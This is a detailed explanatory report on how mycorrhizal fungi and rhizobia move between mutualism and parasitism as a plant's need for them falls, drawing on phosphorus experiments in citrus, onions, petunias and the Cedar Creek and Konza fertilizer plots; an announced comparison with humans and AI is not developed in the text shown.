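# How a mutualism changes when one partner's need declines, in soil symbioses and between humans and AI

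## What the mutualism–parasitism continuum is

A mutualism is a relationship between two species that benefits both, such as the one between bees and flowers. Some of the most widespread mutualisms are underground, where fungi and bacteria live in plant roots and trade nutrients for the carbon compounds that plants make by photosynthesis. Many of these relationships depend on a shortage. A plant gains from a fungus that brings it phosphorus because phosphorus is usually hard to get. If a farmer spreads phosphorus on the field, the plant has less use for the fungus, though it may keep feeding the fungus carbon. Biologists have studied what happens next in several kinds of partnership. The same question arises for humans and AI systems, which now supply each other with useful things but may not always need what the other supplies.

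*The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* follows the botanist Anton de Bary in defining symbiosis as any "living together of unlike organisms". The term covers both mutualism, in which both partners gain, and parasitism, in which one gains at the other's expense. Commensalism, in which one gains and the other is unaffected, lies between the two. The host is the organism that houses or feeds a partner, and the symbiont is the partner that lives in or on it. The two main groups of symbionts in this report are arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi and rhizobia. The fungi deliver phosphorus and other nutrients to plants in return for carbon, and the association of root and fungus is called a mycorrhiza. Rhizobia are bacteria that live in the root nodules of clover, beans and other legumes, where they turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use.

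Need, or dependence, is how much worse a party does without what its partner supplies. The two partners in a mutualism can differ widely in how much they need each other. Most plants can survive without mycorrhizal fungi, and in some settings may thrive, while the fungi die without a living plant (Johnson and Gibson, 2021, *Understanding Multilevel Selection May Facilitate Management of Arbuscular Mycorrhizae in Sustainable Agroecosystems*).

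### Net effect and the baseline

A symbiont helps its host if the host does better than it would in the same conditions without the symbiont. How the host does without the symbiont is called the no-interaction baseline. Suppose that feeding a fungus always reduces a plant's growth by 10 units, and that the phosphorus the fungus brings adds less growth as the soil gets richer, because the plant's own roots can take up more. The numbers below are invented.

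| Soil | Growth without fungus | Benefit from fungus | Cost of fungus | Growth with fungus | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 50 | 25 | 10 | 65 | +15 |
| Middling | 75 | 10 | 10 | 75 | 0 |
| Rich | 90 | 4 | 10 | 84 | −6 |

The fungus is a mutualist in the poor soil and a parasite in the rich soil, although it takes the same amount from the plant in both. The result differs only because the plant needs the fungus less in rich soil, as the benefit column of the table shows. A plant with the fungus grows better in rich soil (84) than in poor soil (65), so someone who didn't compare it with a plant grown in the same soil without the fungus would miss the harm.

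Experimenters measure the net effect similarly, by growing plants with and without fungi and weighing them. Friede, Unger and colleagues (2016), in *Conditions Promoting Mycorrhizal Parasitism Are of Minor Importance for Competitive Interactions*, divided the difference in weight by the larger weight, giving an index from −100% to +100%. The plant in the table would score about +23% in poor soil and −7% in rich soil.

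Biologists use a plant's weight as a proxy for its fitness, meaning its survival and reproduction. Jones and Smith (2004), in *Exploring functional definitions of mycorrhizas*, define mutualism as a reciprocal increase in fitness and caution that a bigger plant does not necessarily leave more offspring or live longer. There is even less evidence that the symbiont benefits. According to *Experimental Evolution as an Underutilized Tool for Studying Beneficial Animal–Microbe Interactions*, many studies have shown that microbes benefit hosts, but few have shown that hosts benefit microbes, so some relationships called mutualisms may not be mutual.

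Partner quality is how much a partner benefits a host under stated test conditions. The definition includes the conditions because the fungus in the table would rate as good or bad depending on the soil in the pot.

### The 1997 statement and the dispute over it

The mutualism–parasitism continuum is the range of net effects that a partner can have on a host, from benefit through neutrality to harm. The standard statement for mycorrhizas is by Johnson, Graham and Smith (1997), in *Functioning of mycorrhizal associations along the mutualism-parasitism continuum*. They proposed that a mycorrhizal fungus counts as a parasite when the plant loses more from the symbiosis than it gains, and they gave three kinds of cause. Parasitism can be developmental, as when a seedling has to feed its fungus before the fungus has supplied much in return. It can be environmental, as when fertilizer makes the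 fungus's phosphorus redundant, or when shade reduces the plant's carbon income so that the same amount given to the fungus is a larger share of it. They wrote that it can "possibly" also be genotypic, with some combinations of plant and fungus being a poor match whatever the conditions.

In *Mycorrhizal phenotypes and the Law of the Minimum*, Johnson, Wilson and colleagues (2014) later produced the whole range, from mutualism through commensalism to parasitism, by using shade, extra carbon dioxide and fertilizer to alter the supply of carbon, nitrogen and phosphorus. Phosphorus shortage strongly predicted how much the plant gained from the symbiosis.

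Conditions do not always have so much influence, however. Friede and colleagues planted two grassland species, mouse-ear hawkweed and grey hair-grass, in 360 small plots in a German sand pit, with and without one species of fungus. They used six combinations of light and fertilizer that, by the 1997 reasoning, should have produced relationships ranging from strong mutualism to parasitism. The hawkweed benefited from the fungus in all six. The grass mostly suffered, and how heavily the fungus had colonised its roots mattered more than light or fertilizer. The experiment covered only one season and one fungus, so it does not overturn the other results, but it shows that a partnership's position on the continuum can depend more on which species are involved than on how much fertilizer they get.

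The concept was disputed in 2013 in a single volume of *Plant and Soil*. In *The continuum concept remains a useful framework for studying mycorrhizal functioning*, Johnson and Graham (2013) defended it against recent studies that they read as questioning its validity. As Friede and colleagues summarise the objection, the carbon a plant gives its fungus may be an insignificant loss if photosynthesis can meet the demand. Plants that grow worse with a fungus may instead do so because the fungal route of phosphorus delivery can suppress uptake by the roots themselves, leaving the plant with less phosphorus in total.

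Johnson and Graham conceded that carbon costs and phosphorus benefits are too narrow a basis for prediction, and asked for measurements of both partners' fitness under realistic conditions. They attributed part of the disagreement to vocabulary. Some fields define a parasite as an organism that feeds on a host, and others as one that lowers the host's fitness, so some biologists prefer the term "positive–negative response continuum". In *How useful is the mutualism-parasitism continuum of arbuscular mycorrhizal functioning?*, Smith and Smith (2013) then denied having attacked the continuum. They wrote that their research had overturned some older ideas about the balance of trade between plant and fungus, and that the rest was misunderstanding. Andrew Smith had co-written the 1997 paper.

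Both sides accept that net effects range from benefit to harm and shift with the environment. The mechanism is less settled. If plants lose growth because root uptake is suppressed, that loss can still be counted against the symbiosis, but there is no reason to expect it to stay fixed while the benefit shrinks.

### Three changes that look alike

A field biologist who finds that plants get less from their fungi than they used to could be looking at any of three processes.

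One is a changed outcome. The fungi are the same and do what they always did, but the plant no longer needs their help. The table shows this case, which reverses as soon as the soil becomes poor again.

The relationship can also change through partner turnover, in which worse partners become more common and better ones rarer, even if no individual fungus changes. Johnson and Gibson write that agriculture shifts the community of mycorrhizal fungi towards fast-reproducing species that tolerate disturbance and may do less for the crop, though it does not eliminate the fungi. Recovery then depends on whether better fungi survive nearby.

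Finally, in partner evolution, a lineage of symbionts itself evolves to give less. Yucca moths are a clear example from outside the soil. Yucca plants rely on the moths for pollination, and in return the moths' larvae eat some of the seeds. *From friend to foe and back* (Jäger, Schurr and Allhoff, 2025) describes how some moth lineages stopped pollinating but went on laying their eggs in the flowers.

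To separate the first process from the other two, experimenters often take symbionts from fertilized and unfertilized ground and grow them with the same host in the same soil. If the symbionts perform equally well, only the outcome changed. If those from fertilized ground do worse, the partners differ, and the experimenter has to identify species or strains to tell turnover from evolution. Even then, the two can be hard to distinguish in mycorrhizal fungi. A single fungus contains thousands of nuclei that can differ genetically, and Johnson and Gibson argue that selection among nuclei, among fungi and among whole communities forms a continuum of its own.

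### How mutualisms end

Joel Sachs and Ellen Simms, in their 2006 review *Pathways to mutualism breakdown*, distinguished three outcomes when a mutualism breaks down. A mutualist can shift to parasitism, taking from its host while giving too little back. It can abandon the partnership and live independently. Or the partnership can end in extinction, a particular danger when neither partner can live alone. Kiers, Palmer and colleagues (2010), in *Mutualisms in a changing world*, list parasitism, abandonment and a switch to new partners.

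The shift to parasitism gets the most attention in theory, because a symbiont that benefits from its host without using resources to help it should outcompete one that helps. In bacteria, this shift seems to be rare. In *Evolutionary Transitions in Bacterial Symbiosis*, Sachs and colleagues (2011) reconstructed the history of host association on a family tree of 350 bacterial species. Of 72 evolutionary changes in way of life, they could identify only two that led out of mutualism, one to parasitism and one to free living. They also examined 14 well-studied symbioses and found that four had broken down. In all four, bacteria that had kept a substantial free-living stage had gone back to living free.

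The tree is sparse and includes only species with sequenced genomes. Sachs and colleagues also allow that mutualists which turn parasitic may die out or change again too quickly to leave a trace. The finding is about how partners evolve over very long periods, and it doesn't show how often an unchanged partner starts to do its host more harm than good when a farmer adds fertilizer. But it is a reason not to assume that a partner whose services lose their value will evolve into a parasite, since departure from the mutualism is at least as well documented.

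### What keeps partners cooperative

Biologists give three main explanations for why symbionts persist when they use their own resources to provide a service. Under partner choice, a host directs more resources or interactions to better partners. This doesn't require deliberation, and even a plant root can do it. Under sanctions, a host withholds resources from poor partners after the relationship has begun. Many authors, including Sachs and colleagues, treat sanctions as a form of partner choice. Under partner fidelity feedback, the same host and symbiont stay together for so long that a symbiont benefits from helping its host flourish, even if the host doesn't discriminate between partners. This feedback is strongest where hosts pass symbionts directly to their offspring.

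Partner choice and sanctions work only if the host treats good and bad partners differently, and it has less reason to do so as its need declines. Ji and Bever (2016), in *Plant preferential allocation and fungal reward decline with soil phosphorus*, measured this in a wild onion. They divided each plant's roots between two pots, put a helpful fungus in one and an unhelpful fungus in the other, and used radioactive labels to trace the exchange of carbon and phosphorus. In the poorest soil, the plants sent 3.6 times as much labelled carbon to the roots with the helpful fungus. At twice the phosphorus the ratio was 2.75, and at three and four times there was no significant difference. Yet the helpful fungus delivered nearly five times as much phosphorus per unit of carbon at every level, including those where the plants no longer clearly favoured it. Ji and Bever predict that unhelpful fungi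 will spread in the richer soils, though their nine-week experiment did not track fungal populations.

Over evolutionary time a host can lose the ability to discriminate altogether, and the model of Jäger and colleagues shows why. Let β be the net effect of one interaction on the host: the partner's service minus what the host pays for it. Let α be the host's discrimination ability. The host interacts with frequency

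f = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)),

so a host with α = 0 interacts half the time with any partner, good or bad, and a host with a large α interacts often with good partners and seldom with bad ones. Discrimination has a price, c per unit, and the host's total payoff is fβ − cα. A small increase in α therefore brings the host β²f(1 − f) and costs it c. When β is close to zero the gain disappears and the cost remains, so selection removes discrimination. At the model's standard price of 0.1, a host that starts with none gains from acquiring some only if β is above about 0.63 or below about −0.63. A partner that hardly matters, in either direction, is not worth the expense of telling apart.

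After that the process reinforces itself, because weaker discrimination penalises partners less for giving less, and they evolve to give even less. Jäger and colleagues find a tipping point as the partner's cost of providing its service rises from the standard value of 0.6 to about 0.8. The stable mutualism then vanishes and the pair evolves towards parasitism, and lowering the cost again does not restore the mutualism. They liken long-term nitrogen enrichment of soil to such a rise, since rhizobia would have to supply more nitrogen to give a plant the same benefit. They know of no experiment that has looked for such a tipping point.

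## Mycorrhizal fungi in phosphorus-rich soil

A plant and its fungi can move along the continuum between mutualism and parasitism within a single growing season, before either partner has had time to evolve. When soil phosphorus rises, the plant may let fungi colonise less of its root system and divide its carbon among them differently. If it adjusts well, it gives the fungi less carbon as its need for them falls; otherwise it keeps giving them carbon for phosphorus it could take up on its own.

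### Two routes into the plant

Plants take up phosphorus as phosphate, which dissolves poorly and hardly moves through soil. Soil water rarely holds more than 10 micromoles of phosphate per litre, while a plant cell holds at least a hundred times that concentration. A root therefore uses energy to take phosphate in, and it soon depletes the millimetre or two of soil around it.

The second route, described in the review *Soil to Cytoplasm* (Ansari, Kobilov and colleagues, 2026), starts beyond that emptied zone. The fungus's thread-like hyphae take up phosphate and link it into chains called polyphosphate, which travel along the hyphae into the root. There the fungus breaks the chains down and releases phosphate at arbuscules, branching structures that it forms inside root cells. The plant takes in the phosphate through transporter proteins that it makes in response to the fungus. The plant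 supplies the fungus with carbon as sugars and fatty acids. *Carbon and phosphorus exchange rates in arbuscular mycorrhizas depend on environmental context* (Lekberg, Jansa and colleagues, 2024) cites an average transfer of 6% of the carbon a plant fixes, though estimates vary widely.

Phosphorus uptake through the fungus can largely replace the plant's own uptake instead of adding to it. A colonised plant can turn down the genes for its own phosphate transporters until nearly all its phosphorus comes through the fungus, according to Nouri, Breuillin-Sessoms and colleagues (2014), in *Phosphorus and Nitrogen Regulate Arbuscular Mycorrhizal Symbiosis in Petunia hybrida*.

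### Mycorrhizal growth response

The mycorrhizal growth response is the weight of plants grown with fungi divided by the weight of plants grown without them in the same soil. The fungi helped the plants if the value is above 1 and harmed them if it is below 1.

Suppose that a plant with a fungus weighs 6 grams in any soil. Without the fungus, it weighs 2 grams in poor soil, 5 grams in fertilized soil and 6.5 grams in heavily fertilized soil. The response, which is the weight with the fungus divided by the weight without it, is then 3 in poor soil, 1.2 in fertilized soil and 0.92 in heavily fertilized soil. The colonised plant's weight stays the same, so the response falls only because fertilizer gives the uncolonised plant the benefit that the fungus would have provided.

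The ratio can also fall because colonised plants grow less. *Arbuscular mycorrhiza alters the nutritional requirements in Salvia miltiorrhiza* describes the growth of this sage, which is used in Chinese medicine, at four levels of phosphorus fertilizer. As in the example, the response was highest with no added phosphorus and fell as phosphorus rose. But the fertilizer reduced the growth of the colonised plants and did not increase the weight of the uncolonised ones. The partnership became less productive without the plants becoming better able to feed themselves, and someone who saw only the ratio could not tell this from a decline in their need for the fungus.

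Jason Hoeksema and colleagues have twice pooled published experiments to find out what predicts how plants respond to mycorrhizal fungi. Both meta-analyses covered ectomycorrhizal fungi, which live mostly on trees, as well as arbuscular ones. In the first, in 2010, when they looked at one factor at a time, they found that plants gained most when they were short of phosphorus but not of nitrogen. When they compared many factors together, the kind of plant and the use of nitrogen fertilizer predicted the response much better than the other factors did. Prairie grasses adapted to warm conditions, for example, gained more than cool-season grasses, and more than plants that already had nitrogen-fixing bacteria. In the later analysis, of 646 combinations of plant and fungus, evolutionary history explained substantially more of the variation than ecological factors did. So phosphorus helps to predict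 when a given plant will gain from a given fungus, but it predicts poorly which plants gain.

### A carbon budget for citrus

If a fungus gives a plant nothing useful, the carbon it takes is a loss to the plant. Peng, Eissenstat and colleagues (1993) measured that loss in Volkamer lemon, a citrus rootstock, in *Growth depression in mycorrhizal citrus at high-phosphorus supply*. They grew plants with and without one species of fungus, at two levels of phosphorus, and recorded how much carbon dioxide whole plants took in and gave off.

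At the high phosphorus level, colonised and uncolonised plants had similar phosphorus concentrations, and their shoots took in and gave off similar amounts of carbon. But 52 days after transplanting, the roots and soil of the colonised plants gave off 37% more carbon dioxide per day. The uncolonised plants gained 20% more carbon each day relative to the carbon they already contained, although an estimate from growth rates put the difference at about 10%.

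Peng and colleagues then worked out where the extra 37% came from:

| Source of the extra respiration | Share of the extra | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A larger root system | 51% | 19 |
| Building roots richer in fats | 10% | 4 |
| Remainder, possibly the fungus's own upkeep and growth | 39% | 14 |

The plant's own roots thus accounted for more than half of the extra carbon use. Colonised plants had 19% more root by dry weight, even though phosphorus was plentiful and more root brought no obvious advantage. The fungus's share is the least certain of the three figures because it is the remainder after subtracting the other two from the total.

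The loss also appears in orchards. Graham and Eissenstat (1998), in *Field evidence for the carbon cost of citrus mycorrhizas*, planted young Valencia orange trees on four kinds of rootstock in sandy Florida soil. They gave half the plots phosphate, and in each group they drenched the soil around half the trees with benomyl, a fungicide that suppresses mycorrhizal fungi. After three seasons, the stems of treated trees had grown 5–17% more than those of untreated trees on the three slower-growing rootstocks, and 2–9% more on the fastest-growing, Volkamer lemon. Graham and Eissenstat had expected 9–14% from glasshouse results. Partial suppression of the fungi was enough to have an effect, since the largest gain came on a rootstock where benomyl had only cut colonisation from 90% of the sampled root pieces to about 70%.

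Benomyl can also kill fungi that cause disease, so Graham and Eissenstat looked for the one citrus root pathogen that it was known to control, and found none. A more serious limit is that all the trees had enough phosphorus, even those that received no phosphate. The experiment shows that the fungi somewhat reduce growth in well-fed trees, but it included no phosphorus-starved trees, in which the fungi might have produced a net benefit. More recently, *Arbuscular Mycorrhizal Symbiosis Imposes a Net Carbon Cost on Maize* (Dau, Wongkaew and colleagues, 2026) reported a net carbon cost in a cereal crop.

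### How plants limit colonisation

A plant could avoid most of this loss by keeping fungi out when it has enough phosphorus, and many plants do so to some extent. Roots that are short of phosphate release compounds called strigolactones, which make fungal spores germinate and hyphae branch at concentrations as low as 10⁻¹³ moles per litre. Two groups of proteins control the release. PHR proteins switch on the genes that a plant uses when phosphate is scarce, and SPX proteins block them. Ansari and colleagues describe the sequence:

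1. When a cell has plenty of phosphate, it also has plenty of small signalling molecules called inositol pyrophosphates.
2. With these molecules present, SPX proteins bind to PHR proteins and prevent them from pairing up and attaching to DNA. The genes for making strigolactones stay off, as do those for the transporters that take in phosphate from a fungus.
3. When phosphate runs short, the level of inositol pyrophosphates falls. SPX proteins lose their hold on PHR proteins, and the cell breaks the SPX proteins down.
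4. The PHR proteins then switch the genes on, and the root releases strigolactones and can receive phosphate from the fungi that arrive.

This control works across the whole plant. When experimenters divided the roots of pea plants and gave phosphate to one part, strigolactone release and colonisation fell in the other parts too. Some signal must travel down from the shoot. Candidates include small RNA molecules, the hormone cytokinin and phosphate itself. The drop in strigolactones can't fully explain the drop in colonisation, because adding strigolactones to plants with ample phosphate does not restore it. Nouri and colleagues suggest that plants may also restrain fungi by giving them less carbon.

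A physical model suggests one way that could happen. Dreyer, Spitz and colleagues (2019), in *Nutrient exchange in arbuscular mycorrhizal symbiosis from a thermodynamic point of view*, simulated the two cell membranes, one plant and one fungal, that every traded molecule has to cross. Both partners pump protons outwards and use the resulting voltage to draw nutrients in. An earlier version of the model, combined with basic economics, could explain the effect of fertilizer. Once the roots get plenty of phosphate directly, phosphate from the fungus is worth less, and the transporters settle into a state that cuts the fungus off from sugar. The model shows only that known transporters could produce this result.

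A petunia starved of nitrogen hosts mycorrhizal fungi even when it has more than enough phosphorus. Nouri and colleagues gave petunias a high dose of phosphate and a solution of other nutrients, and the fungus colonised only 3% of the roots. When they left nitrate out of the solution, colonisation recovered to more than 30%. Leaving out sulphur, potassium, calcium or iron also raised it, but by less.

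The fungus does not appear to have helped by supplying the missing nitrogen. Among petunias given phosphate and no other fertilizer, colonised plants had even lower leaf levels of several nutrients than uncolonised ones. Nouri and colleagues concluded that the fungus was acting like a parasite, consuming carbohydrates while retaining minerals. The measurements come from three plants per treatment. If they are right, the plant's own shortage opens the root to fungi, whether or not the fungus can relieve it.

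Citrus seems to have weaker control over colonisation. In the orange orchard, phosphate fertilizer did not reduce colonisation, and in mature orchards with very high phosphorus the fungi still occupy 60–80% of sampled root pieces. Graham and Eissenstat (1994) note in an earlier review that citrus types that depend less on fungi slow colonisation when phosphorus is high, but do not limit its final extent.

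### Choosing between fungi

Keeping fungi out is an imprecise form of control, since one root system usually hosts several fungi and some help the plant more than others. In Ji and Bever's divided-root experiment, wild onions favoured a helpful fungus over an unhelpful one in poor soil, but no longer clearly did so in richer soil. Ji and Bever also measured how much carbon each fungus lost.

Ji and Bever exposed the leaves of 40 plants to radioactive carbon dioxide in the week before harvest. They had also buried a different radioactive form of phosphorus on each side of the roots, and swapped the two forms between fungi in half the plants so that any difference in uptake or detection would cancel out. In the poorest soil, plants sent 35% of their labelled carbon to the roots with the helpful fungus, compared with 10% in soil with four times as much phosphorus. The roots with the unhelpful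 fungus received about 10% at every phosphorus level, so only the helpful fungus's share fell.

The side with the helpful fungus delivered 16 times as much labelled phosphorus as the other side in the poorest soil, 11.5 times as much in soil with twice the phosphorus, and a little over 5 times as much at the two highest levels. This lead shrank because the plant sent the helpful fungus less carbon, though the fungus kept its advantage in phosphorus delivered per unit of carbon at every level.

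In a separate set of 72 pots, onions with the helpful fungus still outgrew those without any fungus at each of the four phosphorus levels, though the margin shrank as phosphorus rose. Onions with the unhelpful fungus grew no better than those without. So the plants stopped favoring the better fungus well before it became a burden. Ji and Bever mention one possible reason, which the ecologist Alastair Fitter proposed in 2006. A root may send carbon to the spots where it detects phosphate arriving, though nobody knows whether roots do this. A high background level of phosphate would make those spots harder to detect.

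Species also differ in how well they protect themselves. Grman (2009), in *Plant sanctions cannot prevent parasitism by cheating mycorrhizal fungi*, compared two prairie grasses, big bluestem and little bluestem, with two pasture grasses, smooth brome and couch grass. She expected the prairie grasses to gain more from fungi in poor soil, to suffer more from them in rich soil, and to be worse at cutting them off. They did gain more in poor soil, but in rich soil big bluestem was the only one of the four grasses to suffer strong parasitism.

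A plant's gain from the fungi when phosphorus is scarce therefore doesn't reliably predict its loss when phosphorus is plentiful. Grman attributes the difference to sanctions, because fungal abundance depended on the plant species as well as on phosphorus. That evidence is indirect, since fungi can be scarce for reasons other than the plant withholding carbon. She suggests that plant species that cannot protect themselves may be the ones that disappear from natural grasslands as nutrients build up. Over much longer periods, some plant lineages have lost the symbiosis.

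### Why some colonised plants grow less

Mycorrhizal fungi quite often harm plants in phosphorus-poor soil too, so plentiful phosphorus does not seem to be the only cause of harm. *A new model of carbon and phosphorus transfers in arbuscular mycorrhizas* (Landis and Fraser, 2008) starts from experiments that John Klironomos published in 2003. He grew many plant species with a single fungus at low but typical levels of phosphorus, and about half the plants ended up smaller than uncolonised plants of the same species. This is puzzling because some plants can exclude fungi when phosphorus is high, and excluding a harmful fungus should benefit them in poor soil as well.

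Landis and Fraser answer that a plant short of phosphorus has to put carbon into roots, fungi or both before it can tell which will help. Phosphate is patchy and immobile, so a root can't sense how much lies beyond the soil it has already emptied. Landis and Fraser built a simulation in which each partner passes on nutrients according to its own internal needs, with no fixed rate of exchange between carbon and phosphorus. In it, colonised plants ranged from 20% lighter to 55% heavier than uncolonised ones. The real plants ranged from about 50% lighter to 50% heavier, so the model reproduces the gains well but the losses only in part. Its central assumption does fit the petunias, which let a fungus colonise them when they were short of nitrogen but did not visibly benefit.

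Some of the losses in such experiments may occur because the plants are grown in pots. A pot holds a fixed amount of phosphorus, and the plant cannot use whatever the fungus keeps in its own tissues. In open ground, hyphae can reach phosphorus that the roots would not reach on their own.

The citrus results help resolve whether colonised plants grow less because they give the fungi too much carbon or because their own roots take up less phosphorus. If reduced uptake were the cause, colonised plants should be short of phosphorus, but the lemon plants had similar concentrations with and without the fungus. In the orchard, fungicide lowered the phosphorus in the leaves and the trees grew faster. The fungi had therefore been raising the trees' phosphorus while slowing their growth, which is hard to explain unless they were taking too much carbon. Some plants photosynthesise more when colonised,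 which may make up for the lost carbon, but the lemon plants did not.

The evidence that carbon loss reduces growth is weaker in other cases. The petunias that received only phosphate had lower levels of several nutrients when the fungus was present, and their genes for direct phosphate uptake were less active, so they may have lost minerals as well as carbon. *Using High-Throughput Phenotyping to Explore Growth Responses to Mycorrhizal Fungi and Zinc* reports that shoots of tomato, barley and *Medicago*, a relative of alfalfa, all grew less with a common fungus. The difference became visible 33 days after planting in tomato, 39 in *Medicago* and 43 in barley. The paper leaves the mechanism unresolved and suggests that researchers publish too few neutral and negative results. The cause of reduced growth may well differ between plants.

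Measuring plants by weight also misses some benefits. Fungi can supply nitrogen and other minerals, and they can help plants withstand drought, disease and insects. Petunias that received only water grew no bigger with the fungus, but their leaves contained more phosphorus, calcium and zinc. A well-watered plant in sterilised soil needs little protection, so an experiment may show only what the fungus takes from the plant and miss the protection it gives in the field. The orange trees grew outdoors and still did better with less fungus, but Graham and Eissenstat irrigated them in dry periods and had chosen a site without the root disease that the fungicide controls.

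### Whole grassland communities

Most of these experiments used one plant with one or two fungi. Lekberg and colleagues tested whether plants and fungi that had long lived together would behave the same way. They dug up 72 intact pieces of grassland, each about 25 centimetres across, from three sites in Montana and three in North Dakota. The Montana soils contained about ten times as much available phosphorus as the North Dakota soils. Every piece included grasses and blanketflower, a yellow wildflower, and spent two months in a glasshouse in Montana.

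The team then put radioactive phosphorus inside mesh cylinders that hyphae could enter but roots could not. As a check, they rotated some of the cylinders every day to break the hyphae. Almost no radioactivity reached the plants near those cylinders, so the radioactive phosphorus measured in the other plants had come through fungi. To trace carbon, the team gave most of the communities carbon dioxide containing a heavier form of carbon.

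Lekberg and colleagues found that fungi supplied a larger share of the plants' phosphorus in the richer soils, the opposite of what they had expected. Labelled phosphorus made up about 3.5 times as large a share of the shoots' total phosphorus in plants from the Montana sites as in plants from North Dakota. Blanketflower seedlings planted into each community showed the same pattern. Yet the amount of carbon reaching the fungi in the soil did not differ significantly between the regions. As soil phosphorus rose, mature blanketflowers received more phosphorus for each unit of carbon they gave the fungi, while grasses did not.

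The fungi in North Dakota may themselves have been short of phosphorus and had little to pass on. Other experiments have found that fungi in very poor soil deliver more after someone adds phosphate. In Montana, the balance of nutrients in the shoots suggested a nitrogen shortage, which could keep a plant receptive to fungi, as it did in the petunias. One model suggests that even in rich soil, a plant may use fewer resources by trading carbon for phosphorus than by taking phosphorus up directly, though Lekberg and colleagues note that this contradicts much experimental work. Or plants may keep their fungi in case phosphorus later runs low.

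The result is weaker evidence against the continuum than it first seems. Lekberg and colleagues measured how much phosphorus the fungi delivered, but grew no plants without fungi for comparison. A large delivery does little for a plant that could have taken up enough phosphorus by itself, so the Montana fungi could have been delivering more while helping less. The study does undermine the assumption that plants and fungi trade less as soil phosphorus rises. The team did not add phosphorus to any soil, and the fungal communities differed between the two regions, so the comparison combines the effect of richer soil on a plant with the effect of the fungi living there.

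## Eight years of fertilizer and the fungi of Cedar Creek

Nancy Johnson, an ecologist who later co-wrote the 1997 paper on the mutualism–parasitism continuum, tested whether fertilizer changes the fungi themselves by comparing fungi from fertilized and unfertilized plots at Cedar Creek, a research reserve 50 kilometres north of Minneapolis. She published the results in 1993 as *Can fertilization of soil select less mutualistic mycorrhizae?*

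Her hypothesis starts from the observation that a plant short of nutrients releases more carbohydrate from its roots than a well-fed plant does and supports more mycorrhizal fungi. Fertilizer therefore leaves the fungi with less carbohydrate. Fungi that are good at extracting carbohydrate from a root that releases little should then spread at the expense of the rest. If those fungi also benefit the plant less, fertilizer has selected inferior partners.

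The last step does not necessarily follow, because a fungus could also survive on little carbohydrate by using little, and it would then take less from the plant. Ji and Bever predict that unhelpful fungi will spread in rich soil because the plant fails to favour the better fungus. This is a different mechanism, and both could operate at once.

### The 1993 experiment

Johnson first compared the fungi in six plots that had received fertilizer for eight years with those in six plots that had received none. In the fertilized plots, *Scutellospora calospora*, *Glomus occultum* and two species of *Gigaspora* had become relatively scarce, while *Glomus intraradix* had become more common.

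She then grew big bluestem in a greenhouse with fungi from the fertilized plots, fungi from the unfertilized plots, or no mycorrhizal fungi. She grew each group under four nutrient treatments to see whether the fungi from fertilized plots did better when nutrients were plentiful.

After one month, plants with fungi from fertilized plots were smaller than plants with fungi from unfertilized plots. After three months, they had produced fewer flower heads. Inside the roots, the fungi from fertilized plots had formed fewer arbuscules, which exchange nutrients with the plant, but just as many vesicles, which store the fungus's own reserves. Johnson inferred that these fungi supplied less and were worse for the plant overall. The evidence is indirect because it comes from counting structures, not from tracing carbon and phosphorus.

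The difference in shoot mass had disappeared by three months. The difference in flower heads is arguably more important, because flowering is closer to reproduction, but it is a single measure from a greenhouse. By three months the plants without fungi were the smallest in every nutrient treatment. The fungi from fertilized ground were therefore "inferior" in the sense that they were further down the continuum than the alternative fungi, but they were not parasitic, because plants grew larger with them than with no fungi.

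The fertilizer contained nitrogen, phosphorus and other nutrients, so the experiment cannot show which of them was responsible. It shows that some species of fungi replaced others, but provides no evidence that any single species evolved to give less.

### A repeat at two prairies

In *Plant winners and losers during grassland N-eutrophication differ in biomass allocation*, Johnson, Rowland and colleagues (2008) describe a similar test at Cedar Creek and at Konza Prairie in Kansas. The Cedar Creek plots had received nitrogen and phosphorus for nine years, and the Konza plots had received only nitrogen for eleven. At each site, they chose one grass that had declined under fertilizer and one that had spread. They grew 480 plants in total.

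To keep leftover fertilizer from affecting the result, they used soil from both fertilized and unfertilized plots in every pot. Pots with fungi from fertilized plots contained 30 grams of living soil from those plots and 30 grams of sterilized soil from unfertilized ones. Pots with fungi from unfertilized plots had the reverse, so all the pots had the same nutrients and differed only in their living organisms.

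| Site | Grass | Change in the field under fertilizer | Growth with fungi from fertilized plots, compared with fungi from unfertilized plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar Creek | Big bluestem | Declined | Worse |
| Cedar Creek | Couch grass | Spread | No difference |
| Konza | Big bluestem | Declined | No significant difference |
| Konza | Switchgrass | Spread | Worse |

The results for big bluestem from Cedar Creek match the 1993 result, but those for big bluestem from Konza do not. Johnson and colleagues attribute the difference to soil phosphorus. Cedar Creek soil contained about 40 milligrams of available phosphate per kilogram, and Konza soil about 11. Adding nitrogen at Konza makes plants grow until phosphorus limits them more severely, which makes the fungi more valuable. At Cedar Creek, neither nutrient was likely to be scarce in the fertilized plots, so plants there could gain little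 from the fungi. A spore survey at the two sites fits this explanation. At Cedar Creek, fertilizer nearly eliminated the family that includes *Gigaspora*, but at Konza it made the family more abundant.

Fungi from the fertilized plots at Konza were worse for switchgrass than those from the unfertilized plots, and they built fewer arbuscules in its roots. This is hard to explain if nitrogen made the fungi there more valuable. The experiment is also limited because the team mixed the soil from all ten fertilized plots at each site, and did the same with the ten unfertilized ones. The results therefore show how the two mixtures at each site differ, but not how much that difference varies from plot to plot.

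The fungi improved growth only in pots that received extra nitrogen. This can still be consistent with fertilizer making fungi worse, because the nitrogen in the pots lasted only weeks and changed what the plants needed, while the fertilizer in the field had years to change which fungi were present. In pots without extra nitrogen, plant and fungus were probably both short of it. *Plant–fungus competition for nitrogen erases mycorrhizal growth benefits of Andropogon gerardii* (2016) reports the same problem in big bluestem at four levels of nutrient supply: when nitrogen is scarce, the fungus competes with the plant for it and the growth benefit disappears.

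The 2008 experiment also tested whether changes in the fungi cause the changes in vegetation. If they did, the two spreading grasses might be expected to grow better with fungi from fertilized soil. Neither ever did, and neither grew larger with fungi than without. Couch grass has much finer roots than big bluestem, with nearly five times the length for the same weight, so it can take up nutrients without much help from fungi. It seems to have spread because it grew tall and put less into roots and fungi. Fertilizer therefore lowered the need for fungi at Cedar Creek both by making nutrients easier for each plant to get and by replacing a grass that benefits from fungi with one that hardly does.

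### Adaptation to the scarcest nutrient

Comparing Cedar Creek with Konza suggests that the effect of fertilizer depends on which nutrient was scarce to begin with. *Resource limitation is a driver of local adaptation in mycorrhizal symbioses* (Johnson et al., 2010) tested a related idea without using fertilized plots. The team took big bluestem, soil and fungi from three grasslands and grew them together in every combination of local and foreign. Phosphorus was the scarcest nutrient at Konza and at Fermi in Illinois, and nitrogen was the scarcest at Cedar Creek.

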